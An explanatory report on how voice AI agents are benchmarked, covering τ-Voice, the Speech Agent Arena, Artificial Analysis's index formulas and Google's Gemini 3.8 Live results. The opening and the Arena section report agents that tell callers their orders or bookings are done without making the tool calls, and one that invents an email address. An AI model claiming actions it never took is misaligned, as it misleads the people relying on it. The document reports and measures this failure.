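The agent in this call is Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash Native Audio. It says hello while Patel is still explaining her two problems, then searches the database for an email address it has made up. When that fails, it asks for her details. She spells out her name and gives her postcode, and a minute into the call the agent finds her account and asks which problem to deal with first.

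Patel chooses the jigsaw, and after five seconds of silence she asks again. The agent eventually finds the puzzle in one of her orders and offers to exchange it for one with 500 pieces. She says yes, but the agent doesn't answer and never makes the tool call that would change the order.

She moves on to her address. The agent reads out number 443, she corrects it to 445, and it updates her profile. When she asks it to use the same address for all her orders, it mentions only one pending order and offers to update that. She agrees, and the agent says it has updated the address, but it has again made no tool call. She thanks it and ends the call after almost exactly three minutes.

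The evaluator then compares the database with the correct final state. Patel needed four changes: a new address in her profile, the same address on each of two pending orders, and a different jigsaw. The agent updated only her profile. There is no partial credit, so the agent failed the task.

Patel hung up thinking that the agent had dealt with everything, and a satisfaction survey might have counted the call as a success. The database check showed that two changes she had agreed to were never made and that the agent had overlooked a second order. The task also contains a trap that the agent never reached. Patel asked for the jigsaw first, but under the policy, changing the contents of an order closes it to further changes, so a good agent would have corrected the address on that order before swapping the jigsaw.

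For version 1.0 of its test, Artificial Analysis kept the 278 tasks, GPT-4.1 as the caller, the ElevenLabs voices and the check of the final state. It adapted Sierra's seven caller profiles. Two have standard American accents, and the other five include an elderly woman and speakers with strong Bengali, Sichuan, French and Maharashtrian accents. A model's score was the average of up to three trials.

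### How far voice agents trailed text agents

Sierra's *tau voice benchmarking real time voice agents on real world tasks* reports that the tasks, tools, policies and evaluator are identical to those in the text benchmark, so the voice scores can be compared directly with a text agent's. Ray and colleagues ran each voice agent under two conditions. The clean condition used American accents and had no background noise or interruptions. The realistic condition added other accents, noise, dropouts, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people. Both conditions used telephone compression.

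| Agent | Text | Clean voice | Realistic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | – | 49% | 35% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash Native Audio | – | 31% | 26% |

Under realistic conditions, the best voice agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5. Speech alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. GPT-4.1, which received the same tasks in writing but doesn't reason before it answers, scored only three points higher than Grok did on a clean line. In telecom, GPT-5 scored 90% and GPT-4.1 34%, while Grok scored 58% by voice. The gap between the two text models on those tasks was larger than the gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent.

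Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls on tasks that should have been achievable, since either text models or most voice agents on a clean line had completed them. The most common faults were errors of logic and misheard words. Misheard names and emails were especially harmful because an agent can't do anything else until it identifies the caller. Agents misheard them even when callers spelled them letter by letter. The agents caused most of the failures, but the simulated caller caused 9 of 43 in one group and 5 of 48 in the other, so a perfect agent might have scored less than 100%.

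### Noise, accents and interruptions

To find out which difficulties mattered most, Ray and colleagues added them one at a time to the retail calls:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
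| Everything added | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the effect varied greatly between models. Grok lost 18 points and Google's model lost one. A company with many callers who speak accented English would have had good reason to compare these drops before choosing an agent.

The scores in the table are imprecise. Grok scored 30% with accents alone but 39% with accents, noise and interruptions together, even though the added noise and interruptions should make calls harder. With 114 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score near 40% by almost five points. OpenAI scored 71% on clean calls in one run and averaged 67.5% over two, which implies about 64% in the other. The overall drop from clean to realistic calls was statistically significant for all three companies. But the accents were synthetic, and Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative,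 not definitive.

The simulated caller is also easier to deal with than a real one because it remembers the conversation perfectly and is more patient than most people. The shop's software also responds instantly. The caller receives a transcript of the agent's speech instead of the audio, but this seems to have mattered little, since reviewers could understand the agent's speech in all 91 failed calls.

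GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 38.8% in Artificial Analysis's version of the test, much closer to its score under realistic conditions in the original experiment than to its score under clean ones. A company's own figure can be much higher. Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) gives 67.3% for the model that Artificial Analysis measured at 52.1%. Cleaner audio or different settings could explain the gap.

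### Good timing and finished tasks

Since τ-Voice also records who speaks when, it gives some evidence on whether agents with good timing complete more tasks. In the realistic calls, Grok completed the most tasks even though it started talking before the caller had finished in 84% of turns, compared with 14% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 21% for Google's model. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the result supports measuring timing and task completion separately.

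The timing scores also depend heavily on definitions. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 95.7% on Artificial Analysis's version of Full Duplex Bench. If the four behaviours are weighted equally, it must have handled at least 82.8% of backchannels correctly, even with perfect scores on the other three. But Ray and colleagues found that the same model handled only 2% correctly.

Ray and colleagues count an error whenever the agent stops talking within a second of the "mm-hmm", whereas Artificial Analysis checks whether the model continues its response. A model that pauses briefly and then resumes could therefore fail the first test and pass the second. GPT-4o Realtime did this in 2025, stopping after an average of 0.21 seconds but usually resuming. *TurnBench* (2026), a newer timing benchmark, criticises earlier ones for each defining backchannels and interruptions differently.

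### The first ranking

Artificial Analysis put GPT-Realtime-2 first in June, 1.5 points ahead of Grok Voice 1.0. The table shows the top four models and their component scores, which average exactly to the published index scores.

| Model | Big Bench Audio | Full Duplex Bench | τ-Voice | Index 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 96.6% | 95.3% | 39.8% | 77.2 |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 97.1% | 77.8% | 52.1% | 75.7 |
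| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 81.4% | 95.7% | 38.8% | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 96.6% | 74.3% | 37.7% | 69.5 |

GPT-Realtime-2, Grok and Gemini scored within half a point of each other on Big Bench Audio, a difference worth less than 0.2 points on the index. On τ-Voice, Grok led GPT-Realtime-2 by 12.3 points and Gemini by 14.4, worth 4.1 and 4.8 index points respectively.

Grok had a large lead on τ-Voice because the test was still hard. Every model scored below 53%, so there were many unsolved tasks on which a better agent could pull ahead. These three models had little room to do that on Big Bench Audio.

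The models also differed on Full Duplex Bench, which decided first place. GPT-Realtime-2 beat Grok by 17.5 points on timing. That gave it a 5.8-point advantage on the index, which more than made up for its lower score on simulated service calls. GPT-Realtime-1.5 also finished ahead of Gemini because of timing, despite scoring 15 points lower on Big Bench Audio.

The order at the top therefore depended on weighting the three tests equally. If τ-Voice had counted for half of the index and the other two tests for a quarter each, Grok would have led by 69.8 to 67.9. Equal weights are easy to understand, but a point for ignoring "mm-hmm" is not necessarily worth as much as a point for completing a customer's request. A company that mainly wants orders changed correctly could reasonably have preferred Grok.

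Reasoning still helped with the service calls. On τ-Voice, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from 26.2% at Minimal reasoning to 37.7% at High, and GPT-Realtime-2 rose from 30.8% to 39.8%. These gains of 11.5 and 9 points are less than half the roughly 25 points that the same change added on Big Bench Audio. Big Bench Audio scores also did not reliably predict which model would handle service calls better. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored slightly higher on τ-Voice than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at High, although it got over five times as many Big Bench Audio puzzles wrong.

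The index leaves out speed and price, which would have changed some buyers' choices. Gemini at High ranked last of the four but cost $1.75 per hour of input audio, compared with $3.00 for Grok and $4.14 for GPT-Realtime-2. Deepslate Opal, which scored 62.1 on the index, had the shortest time to first audio at 0.44 seconds, less than a fifth of the time GPT-Realtime-2 took at High.

Most of the room for improvement was in τ-Voice. A perfect score there would have raised Grok's index score by 16 points, compared with only one point for a perfect score on Big Bench Audio. GPT-Realtime-2 had less than two index points to gain from Full Duplex Bench, which Artificial Analysis dropped from the index in August.

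## August 2026: human callers and the formula behind the index

The three tests behind the June index did not involve live people. Big Bench Audio and Full Duplex Bench play recordings to the model, and in τ-Voice a language model plays the customer. On 24 August 2026, Artificial Analysis announced the Speech Agent Arena, in which people call two voice models and choose between them. By the end of the month, results from these calls made up half of the Speech to Speech Index.

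### One task, two calls

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes the callers as paid, screened participants from outside the company. Each round starts with one of 35 scenarios. In 15, the model has to use tools, for example to order two different pizzas and a side dish for less than $45 including delivery. In the other 20, it only has to answer questions using information in its instructions, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours or the price of a yoga class.

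Each participant goes through the same scenario with two models in separate calls, without knowing which models they are, and then has to pick the better call. Participants also answer diagnostic questions, which the company keeps separate from the vote.

The dental booking is the only scenario whose details are public. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, the participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient who is free only in the mornings. Her card has four instructions: give her member number, ask for Tuesday at 9:30, book the earliest free morning if that time is taken, and have the appointment read back to her. The model plays Alex, the receptionist at Brightwater Dental. It must confirm a new patient's registration before booking, and it must look up any fact it can before stating it. Its tools include ones for finding the patient's account, listing free times and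 making the booking. In the company's demonstration recordings, four systems take between 2 minutes 12 seconds and 3 minutes 10 seconds to handle this call.

### From votes to a rating

Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the share of votes that model A should win against model B:

expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) / 400))

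Two models with equal ratings should split the votes evenly. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64% of the votes, and a 200-point lead corresponds to 76%.

Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which means finding the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. The method uses all the votes at once, so the order of the rounds does not matter, and it can compare two models that were rarely paired by using the opponents they have in common. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every model would leave all the expected shares unchanged. Artificial Analysis therefore sets GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1,000 and measures the others from there. It publishes a model's result after at least 100 appearances, provided that the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 75 points either way.

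Participants who notice no difference between two calls must still choose one, so their votes are close to random and pull the ratings together. A vote also doesn't measure how good either call was. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of longer spoken conversations, addresses this by combining pairwise votes with absolute scores against detailed criteria. In the Arena, the only absolute measure that enters the index is whether the model completed the task.

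### Did the model make the booking?

Task Success Rate covers only the 15 scenarios with tools. Two language-model judges assess each call from its transcript.

The first judge decides whether the participant followed the scenario closely enough for the call to count. If the person playing Joanne forgets to ask for the appointment to be read back, the judge keeps the call, because the omission doesn't change the booking. If she asks about prices and hangs up without requesting an appointment, or insists on an afternoon one, the judge excludes the call. It also excludes calls whose transcripts are too damaged to assess.

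The second judge checks the tool calls to see whether the model made the booking with the right details and took no final action that the caller didn't want. The booking must match what the caller finally asked for, so if Joanne accepts Wednesday at 8:45, it must be for that time. The model can still pass if it made a mistake in an earlier lookup or a failed booking attempt, as long as the final booking is correct. "Mitchel" with one *l* can also pass, unless Joanne spelled her name. The model fails if it books a second, unwanted appointment or tells Joanne that everything is booked without making the tool call.

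The rate is successes divided by successes plus model failures. Excluding calls is fair when the participant caused the problem, but it could also hide some bad service. A caller who gives up on a frustrating model before asking for the appointment may not be counted. The judge's instructions limit this by counting calls in which the model misunderstood the caller or hung up too early. Outsiders can't check how often such calls are excluded, because the company doesn't publish participants' recordings or transcripts.

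### Pleasant calls and finished tasks

The first results covered 21 entries, most of them with between 650 and 820 appearances. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives both measures for each. These nine show the range:

| Preference rank | Entry | Elo | Task Success Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 1,046 | 74.6% |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 1,014 | 71.8% |
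| 3 | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| 5 | ElevenLabs Agents (cascaded system) | 937 | 90.5% |
| 7 | GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 914 | 89.8% |
| 9 | Grok Voice 2.0 | 908 | 94.7% |
| 11 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 892 | 91.5% |
| 17 | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 797 | 29.1% |
| 21 | Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 699 | 77.8% |

Callers rated Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal thinking) highest, even though it failed about 25% of its tasks, compared with about 5% for Grok Voice 2.0. Based on the two models' ratings, callers would still be expected to choose Gemini over Grok 69% of the time.

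Artificial Analysis explains that a model can sound as though it has done what the caller asked when the tool call didn't succeed. The same thing happened in τ-Voice when Mei Patel thanked an agent that hadn't changed her orders. The Arena's participants are also playing a part, so a caller can enjoy the conversation and never experience the consequences of a failed booking. A real patient who arrived at Brightwater Dental on Wednesday morning and found that the receptionist had no record of them might vote differently.

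Preference also includes the 20 scenarios with nothing to book or order. If participants receive all scenarios equally often, 57% of the votes come from these calls, where poor tool use doesn't hurt a model. Across all 21 entries, Elo and Task Success Rate are only weakly correlated, at about 0.28. Without Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, which did badly on both, the correlation falls to about 0.19.

On both measures, the leader's 95% interval overlaps with the runner-up's. For preference, Gemini's interval is 1,016 to 1,076 at Minimal and 985 to 1,043 at High. For task success, the interval is 91.5% to 96.8% for Grok Voice 2.0 and 87.7% to 94.3% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 at High. Grok's lead in task success over Gemini at Minimal is clear, since Gemini's interval is only 69.4% to 79.2%. The width of Gemini's interval implies a sample of about 300 calls.

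More reasoning did little to improve scores on these tasks. Gemini scored slightly lower at High than at Minimal, while GPT-Realtime-2 scored 89.8% at High and 84.7% at Minimal. The intervals overlapped for both models. On τ-Voice, both had gained roughly ten points by going from Minimal to High. The difference is probably that booking a dental appointment takes much less thought than changing several orders under a strict policy.

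The cascaded system from ElevenLabs, a speech synthesis company, came third for task success and fifth for preference, although it can't appear in the index. The announcement lists GPT-4o Mini as the system's language model, but a note on the leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unclear which version earned the result.

### Do people prefer faster models?

Artificial Analysis observed that preference generally rises as time to first audio falls. Gemini at Minimal took 0.96 seconds and was rated 1,046, GPT-Realtime-2 at High took 1.14 seconds and was rated 914, and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus took 1.54 seconds and was rated 699. The company says this suggests that responsiveness contributes to callers' preferences.

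The wider results support that claim less clearly than the results for these three models do. Artificial Analysis later listed delays for 17 of the 18 native audio models in the August results, and the correlation between delay and Elo among them is almost zero, at about −0.06. This is largely because Gemini at High ranked second in preference despite having the longest delay, 2.99 seconds. Without it, the correlation is about −0.47, a moderate tendency for faster models to do better. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash is an exception in the other direction, since it started to reply after 0.79 seconds but finished 17th.

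Callers to Gemini at High may have waited less than three seconds, since delays measured on Big Bench Audio's puzzles probably overstate the wait for easy questions. If so, the published delay is a poor measure of how long people waited in the Arena.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that speed caused the votes, because the preferred models also tended to sound more natural and produce fewer odd noises in the conversations the company reviewed. Comparing two thinking levels of one model removes some of these differences, since the voice stays the same, but the results are mixed. Gemini's faster setting beat its slower one by 32 points. GPT-Realtime-2.1's faster setting led by 4 points, too little to mean anything. GPT-Realtime-2 had almost the same delay at both levels, yet callers preferred High by 33 points.

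*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) gives better evidence because its experiment varied only the delay. The 54 participants talked to virtual agents without being told that their delays differed. Of these participants, 31 favoured an agent that took 1.5 seconds to respond, compared with about 18 expected if the three delay levels had made no difference, and 33 disliked one that took 6.5 seconds. Long silences put people off, but those delays were five seconds apart. First-placed Gemini and last-placed Qwen in the Arena were only about 0.6 seconds apart, so speed alone is unlikely to explain their difference of 347 Elo points.

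### Two revisions in one month

Artificial Analysis dates two new versions of the index to August. Version 1.1 added the Arena's preference result to the three existing tests and gave each a quarter of the weight. Version 2.0 then replaced Full Duplex Bench with Task Success Rate:

index = (Big Bench Audio + τ-Voice + Arena Score + Task Success Rate) / 4

A model needs a valid result on all four to receive an index score. Three of them are already percentages. An Elo has no fixed top or bottom, so the company converts it to a scale from 0 to 100:

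Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − frozen Elo) / 400))

This is the same equation that gives the expected share of votes, with an imaginary opponent rated 800. For an Elo of 1,000, the exponent is (800 − 1,000) / 400 = −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, the Arena Score is 100 / 1.316, or about 76.0, which means the model should win about 76% of its votes against that opponent.

GPT-Realtime-1.5 is a convenient check because its Elo is always 1,000. Its four components are 81.4, 38.8, 76.0 and 85.1, which average 70.3, the index score Artificial Analysis lists for it.

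Each further gain in Elo adds less to the Arena Score. Going from 900 to 1,000 raises the score by 12 points, from 64.0 to 76.0, which adds 3 points to the index. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 adds only 2.2 points to the index. The score also depends on the baseline, which is set at 800. With a baseline of 1,000 and the same caller preferences, GPT-Realtime-1.5 would have an Arena Score of 50 and an index score of 63.8.

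### Why the Elo is frozen

A model's Elo can change even when the model stays the same, so an index built on live ratings would drift from week to week. Every new vote changes the fit, and the scale fixes GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1,000. If callers began to choose that model less often, its rating would stay at 1,000 and the others would tend to rise.

Artificial Analysis prevents this by using the Elo that a model had when it became eligible for publication, but a lucky or unlucky start then stays in the index. The rules allow an uncertainty of 75 points either way, so a model rated 1,000 could have an Arena Score anywhere from 67 to 83, a difference of almost four points in the index. Most of the August ratings had an uncertainty of about 27 to 30 points, which shifts the index by less than one point either way.

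The frozen rating can differ widely from the one on the public leaderboard. Grok Voice 2.0 had an index score of 81.3 in Artificial Analysis's November table. Multiplying that by four and subtracting the other three components leaves an Arena Score of 76.9, which corresponds to a frozen Elo of about 1,009. Its August rating was 908, which would have given an index score of 78.3, three points lower. The same calculation gives a frozen Elo above the August one for all 13 comparable models except GPT-Realtime-1.5. The company presumably fixed these ratings after a later fit, so the August leaderboard is not a reliable basis for calculating index scores.

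### What the index gained and lost

The revisions changed the order of the June leaders. In the table, the version 1.0 scores come from Artificial Analysis's June announcement and the version 2.0 scores from its November listing. The middle column is calculated by putting Full Duplex Bench back in place of Task Success Rate.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 (calculated) | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
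| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 77.2 | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

GPT-Realtime-2 had ranked first because of its timing score, and it fell level with Grok Voice 1.0 when the index dropped the timing test. The callers' votes brought Gemini to within half a point of GPT-Realtime-1.5, and Gemini moved ahead once the timing test, on which it had scored 21 points lower, was removed. These shifts didn't require any model to improve or get worse, so June and September scores aren't comparable.

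There were good reasons to drop Full Duplex Bench. Several models scored above 95% on it, which made them hard to tell apart, and it used short samples rather than complete calls. Its scores also didn't predict callers' preferences. Among the 14 models with both a timing score and an August Elo, Gemini at Minimal had the lowest timing score (72.3%) and the highest Elo, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus had the highest timing score (98.4%) and the lowest Elo.

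Another possible explanation for that comparison is that someone reading requests from a card pauses and interrupts less than a customer who is looking for a calendar with a child in the room. Timing could then matter a great deal on real calls even if it hardly matters in the Arena. Under version 2.0, a model that interrupts people loses points only if they vote against it or if the interruption spoils the task. A buyer can't see that weakness in the index, but the company still publishes the timing scores separately. It gives no reason in its version history for removing them from the index.

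Task Success Rate also leaves the top models little room to improve, since six of the 21 entries already scored above 89% in August. It separates the weaker models well, with scores as low as 29.1%.

### Half the index from the same calls

Arena Score and Task Success Rate both come from the Arena, so half of the index now depends on one group of participants and one set of scenarios. An unreliable connection during the test period could lower both scores, and scenarios that happen to suit a model would raise both. The weak correlation between the two scores suggests that they measure different qualities, but their errors may still be related.

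Task completion also has more weight than before. Task Success Rate and τ-Voice both measure it, but they differ greatly in difficulty. Grok Voice 2.0 completed 94.7% of its Arena tasks in August and scored 56.5% on τ-Voice.

Artificial Analysis keeps 34 of the 35 scenarios private so that AI companies can't tune their models to them, as they could with a public test such as Big Bench Audio. But this also means that outsiders can't judge whether the tasks resemble the calls their own business receives, or whether the judges' rules suit them. Every example the company has published is in English, and the other two components also use English, so a high index score is little help to a business whose callers speak another language, such as a clinic in São Paulo.

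Scale AI made a different choice in the voice comparison it launched in March. According to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown*, people talk to a model about whatever they like, and on fewer than 5% of voice prompts the system sends the same prompt to a second hidden model and asks which reply they prefer. The conversations are real, with accents, noise and half-finished sentences. But because people don't share a task, a judge has no list of required tool calls for checking whether the model did what each person wanted.

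## 15 September 2026: what Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored

Google released two voice models that day, Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which Ouyang and Jaganathan call its "most advanced live dialogue models yet". Both understand and speak 97 languages and can switch between them mid-conversation, according to Wheatley. Google also put Extended Thinking into Gmail, the note-taking app Keep, and Gemini Live, the spoken mode of its chatbot, as Li reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (2026).

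Wheatley lists the results that Google published with the launch:

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Thinking | Speech to Speech Index | 82.6 |
| Extended Thinking | Big Bench Audio | 97.7% |
| Extended Thinking | τ-Voice | 68.6% |
| Extended Thinking | τ-Voice-banking | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Speech Agent Arena, preference | second place |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | EVA-Bench | first place |

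The two placings belong to Gemini 3.8 Live, the cheaper model. Anyone who reads the list as describing one product would overestimate how much callers liked the model that scored 82.6.

Artificial Analysis also lists Extended Thinking only at the High thinking level, so a developer who lowers the level to save time or money has no index score for that setting.

### The four parts of the 82.6

The leaderboard lists three of the index's four components as percentages. It lists the live Elo instead of the fourth component, the Arena Score, but the index uses a frozen Elo.

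An Elo that fits comes from a competitor. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), which the company formerly called xAI published on 14 October, has a comparison table that puts Extended Thinking at 990. The conversion is then:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − 990) / 400)) = 100 / (1 + 0.335) = 74.9

| Component | Score | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 97.7 | 24.4 |
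| τ-Voice | 68.6 | 17.2 |
| Task Success Rate | 89.1 | 22.3 |
| Arena Score | 74.9 | 18.7 |
| Index | | 82.6 |

The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Given how the published figures are rounded, only an Elo between about 988 and 994 would produce 82.6. The same calculation reproduces the index scores of the other three models in SpaceXSI's table to within a tenth of a point.

By 16 November the model's live Elo had fallen to 966, which would give an Arena Score of 72.2 and an index score of 81.9. Ten days later Artificial Analysis had it at 960, which would give an index score of 81.7. The published index score stayed at 82.6 throughout. The drop in Elo is about the size of the usual margin of error in the Arena, so callers' opinion of the model may not have changed.

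Extended Thinking fell 17.4 points short of 100 on the index. τ-Voice accounts for 7.9 of those points, the Arena Score for 6.3, and Big Bench Audio for 0.6. However, no model can get the full Arena Score, because that would require an infinite Elo. The highest-rated native model in mid-November had an Elo of 1,089, which converts to an Arena Score of 84.1. With that rating, Extended Thinking would have scored about 84.9 on the index.

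### The cheaper model, released the same day

Gemini 3.8 Live scored 74.5 on the index, 8.1 points below Extended Thinking. The table also includes Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at High, the best-scoring Google model before the launch. All the figures come from the leaderboard of 16 November.

| | Extended Thinking (High) | Gemini 3.8 Live | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 82.6 | 74.5 | 72.0 |
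| Big Bench Audio | 97.7% | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| τ-Voice | 68.6% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| Task Success Rate | 89.1% | 93.2% | 71.8% |
| Elo | 966 | 1,074 | 1,062 |
| Full Duplex Bench (not in the index) | 91.9% | 96.1% | 74.3% |
| Time to first audio | 1.35 s | 1.18 s | 2.99 s |
| Cost per hour of input audio | $3.50 | $0.84 | $1.75 |

Extended Thinking leads Gemini 3.8 Live because of τ-Voice, which adds 9.6 index points to the lead. Big Bench Audio adds another 1.5, while task success reduces the lead by 1.0 and callers' preference by 2.0. On the average of the three components other than τ-Voice, Gemini 3.8 Live, the cheaper model, would be ahead by 89.3 to 87.2.

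Gemini 3.8 Live did well on tasks in the Arena and badly on τ-Voice, probably because an Arena task like booking Joanne Mitchell's one appointment is much easier than a τ-Voice task like making Mei Patel's four changes. Extended Thinking's score on τ-Voice corresponds to about 191 of 278 tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Live's to about 84.

The cheaper model, Gemini 3.8 Live, could owe its lead on the Arena's simpler tasks to chance. Artificial Analysis gives each Task Success Rate a Wilson interval, a margin of error suited to percentages close to 100. If it judged about 300 calls for each model, as it seems to have done for most models in August, the intervals would run from 85.1% to 92.1% for Extended Thinking and from 89.8% to 95.5% for Gemini 3.8 Live. These overlap, so it is safer to say that Extended Thinking had no advantage on these calls than that it was worse.

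The difference in preference is less likely to be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Live's lead of 108 Elo points means callers would be expected to choose it over Extended Thinking about 65% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at both of its thinking levels, was also ahead of Extended Thinking. Callers therefore liked Extended Thinking least of the four, although it had the highest index score of Google's models.

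We can only guess why they liked it less. Extended Thinking starts its replies slightly later than Gemini 3.8 Live and scores four points lower on conversational timing. It also talks about what it is doing, which may help during a long search but annoy someone who only wants a swimming pool's opening hours. More than half of the Arena's scenarios are enquiries like that, which need little reasoning.

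Extended Thinking costs more than four times as much as the other model. A company whose callers speak for a thousand hours a month would pay roughly $3,500 for Extended Thinking and $840 for the other model, if its calls cost the same as the test questions. The extra $2,660 would probably bring no benefit for dental bookings. It could be worth paying for complicated order changes, because a paid member of staff may have to handle every call that the model fails to resolve. This agrees with Google's advice on when to use each model.

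### Twice the price of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at half the delay

Extended Thinking scored 10.6 points higher on the index than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at High. Almost all of the gain came from using tools to complete tasks. Better τ-Voice results added 7.7 points, and better task success in the Arena added 4.3. Big Bench Audio, the other score in Google's headline, added only 0.3, and lower caller preference subtracted 1.7.

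The Speech to Speech Index no longer includes Full Duplex Bench, on which Extended Thinking scored 17.6 points higher than the older model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Under the June formula, which included that test, Extended Thinking would have scored 86.1, which is 16.6 points above the 69.5 that Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

All of these τ-Voice scores are from version 1.0 of the test. Artificial Analysis has since added version 2.0, with 150 tasks and a stronger language model simulating the caller, and warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

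The cost rose from $1.75 to $3.50 per hour of input audio. According to a caption in *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, the company scales the cost of completing 40 fixed questions from Big Bench Audio to an hour of question audio, so the figure is not the price of an hour-long phone call. It depends on how much a model generates in response, including its thinking. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live costs $1.50 at Minimal and $1.75 at High for the same questions, although Google lists the same audio prices for both levels, $0.35 for an hour of input and $1.38 for an hour of output.

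Logic puzzles require more reasoning than most calls, so Extended Thinking might cost less than $3.50 per hour of caller speech on an ordinary call, or more if it talks a lot while it works. The comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar amount because every model gets the same 40 questions.

### Thinking and talking at once

The delay fell from 2.99 to 1.35 seconds, while the Big Bench Audio score rose slightly. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, developers had to choose between speed and accuracy.

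Google DeepMind advertises that Extended Thinking narrates its progress while it works. A caller who asks for a complicated flight change might hear that the agent has found the booking, then that it is comparing two later flights, and finally which one is cheaper. Meanwhile, the caller can add that she would rather not leave before nine.

Several designs could produce this behavior. DeepLearning.AI's *one model talks another one thinks* describes two from other companies. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Omni's "thinker", which generates text, and its "talker", which generates speech, as a single system. Thinking Machines Lab instead paired one model that conducts the conversation with a second that reasons in the background, a design similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1. Google DeepMind's product page doesn't place Extended Thinking in either group. The technical figures it gives are limits of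 128,000 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens, the same as for Gemini 3.8 Live.

The choice of design would affect how the model fails. If a second model does the thinking, the first has to talk before the result is available, and its reply may include a promise that turns out to be impossible to keep. A single system could make the same mistake, but it wouldn't lose information by passing it between models. A developer who doesn't know the design has to find such problems by testing.

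### Does "let me check" stop the clock?

Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio up to the first token of audio output, even if that token isn't part of an answer. If the model opens with "let me check that", the measurement ends at "let".

Suppose two models take Joanne's call. One says "let me check that" after 1.3 seconds and offers her an appointment on Wednesday at 8:45 after five seconds in total. The other is silent for three seconds and then offers her the same appointment. The first model's time to first audio is 1.7 seconds shorter, but Joanne waits two seconds longer for its answer.

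It is uncertain whether Extended Thinking does this on the test questions. Big Bench Audio involves no tools, so the model has no calendar to check, though it could still say that it is working through the puzzle. Moving Gemini 3.1 Flash Live from Minimal to High added 2.03 seconds to its delay. Extended Thinking starts to speak only 0.17 seconds later than Gemini 3.8 Live, yet it answers 60 more questions per thousand correctly. The additional reasoning must take some time, but very little of that time falls between the end of the question and the first sound.

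The model may do some of its reasoning before the 1.35 seconds begin, while the question is still playing, as StepFun's models were meant to do. It may also keep reasoning after it starts to talk, which is what Google advertises. Google may also run the new model on faster hardware. The second explanation is probably at least partly true, and if so, the 1.35 seconds understates how long a caller waits for an answer. Nobody can say by how much, because the leaderboard doesn't report the time to the answer itself.

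A holding phrase may still be useful because it breaks the silence, but starting to speak early did not make Extended Thinking popular. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at High was rated 96 Elo points higher in November, although its published delay was more than twice as long.

### A bank with 698 documents

The lowest score in Google's list is 35.1% on τ-Voice-banking. Artificial Analysis, which calls the test τ-Banking, says it involves customers calling a fictional bank about accounts, credit cards and payments. GPT-5.5 plays the customer, and a call can last up to 40 minutes.

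In τ-Voice's shop and airline calls, the agent receives the rules before the conversation begins, but in the bank calls it must find them among 698 documents. It can search by keyword or by meaning, and it can look through the files with read-only commands. If a caller wants a fee refunded, the agent must find the rule that covers it, notice any exceptions, and make the right change to her account while she is on the line. In 88 of the 97 tasks, the evaluator checks only whether the bank's database ends up in the correct state, and in the other nine it checks the agent's actions.

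A score of 35.1% would correspond to 34 successes out of 97 tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each task only once, and with so few tasks the true success rate could be from about 26% to 45%. Even at 45%, more than half of the callers would not get the right result.

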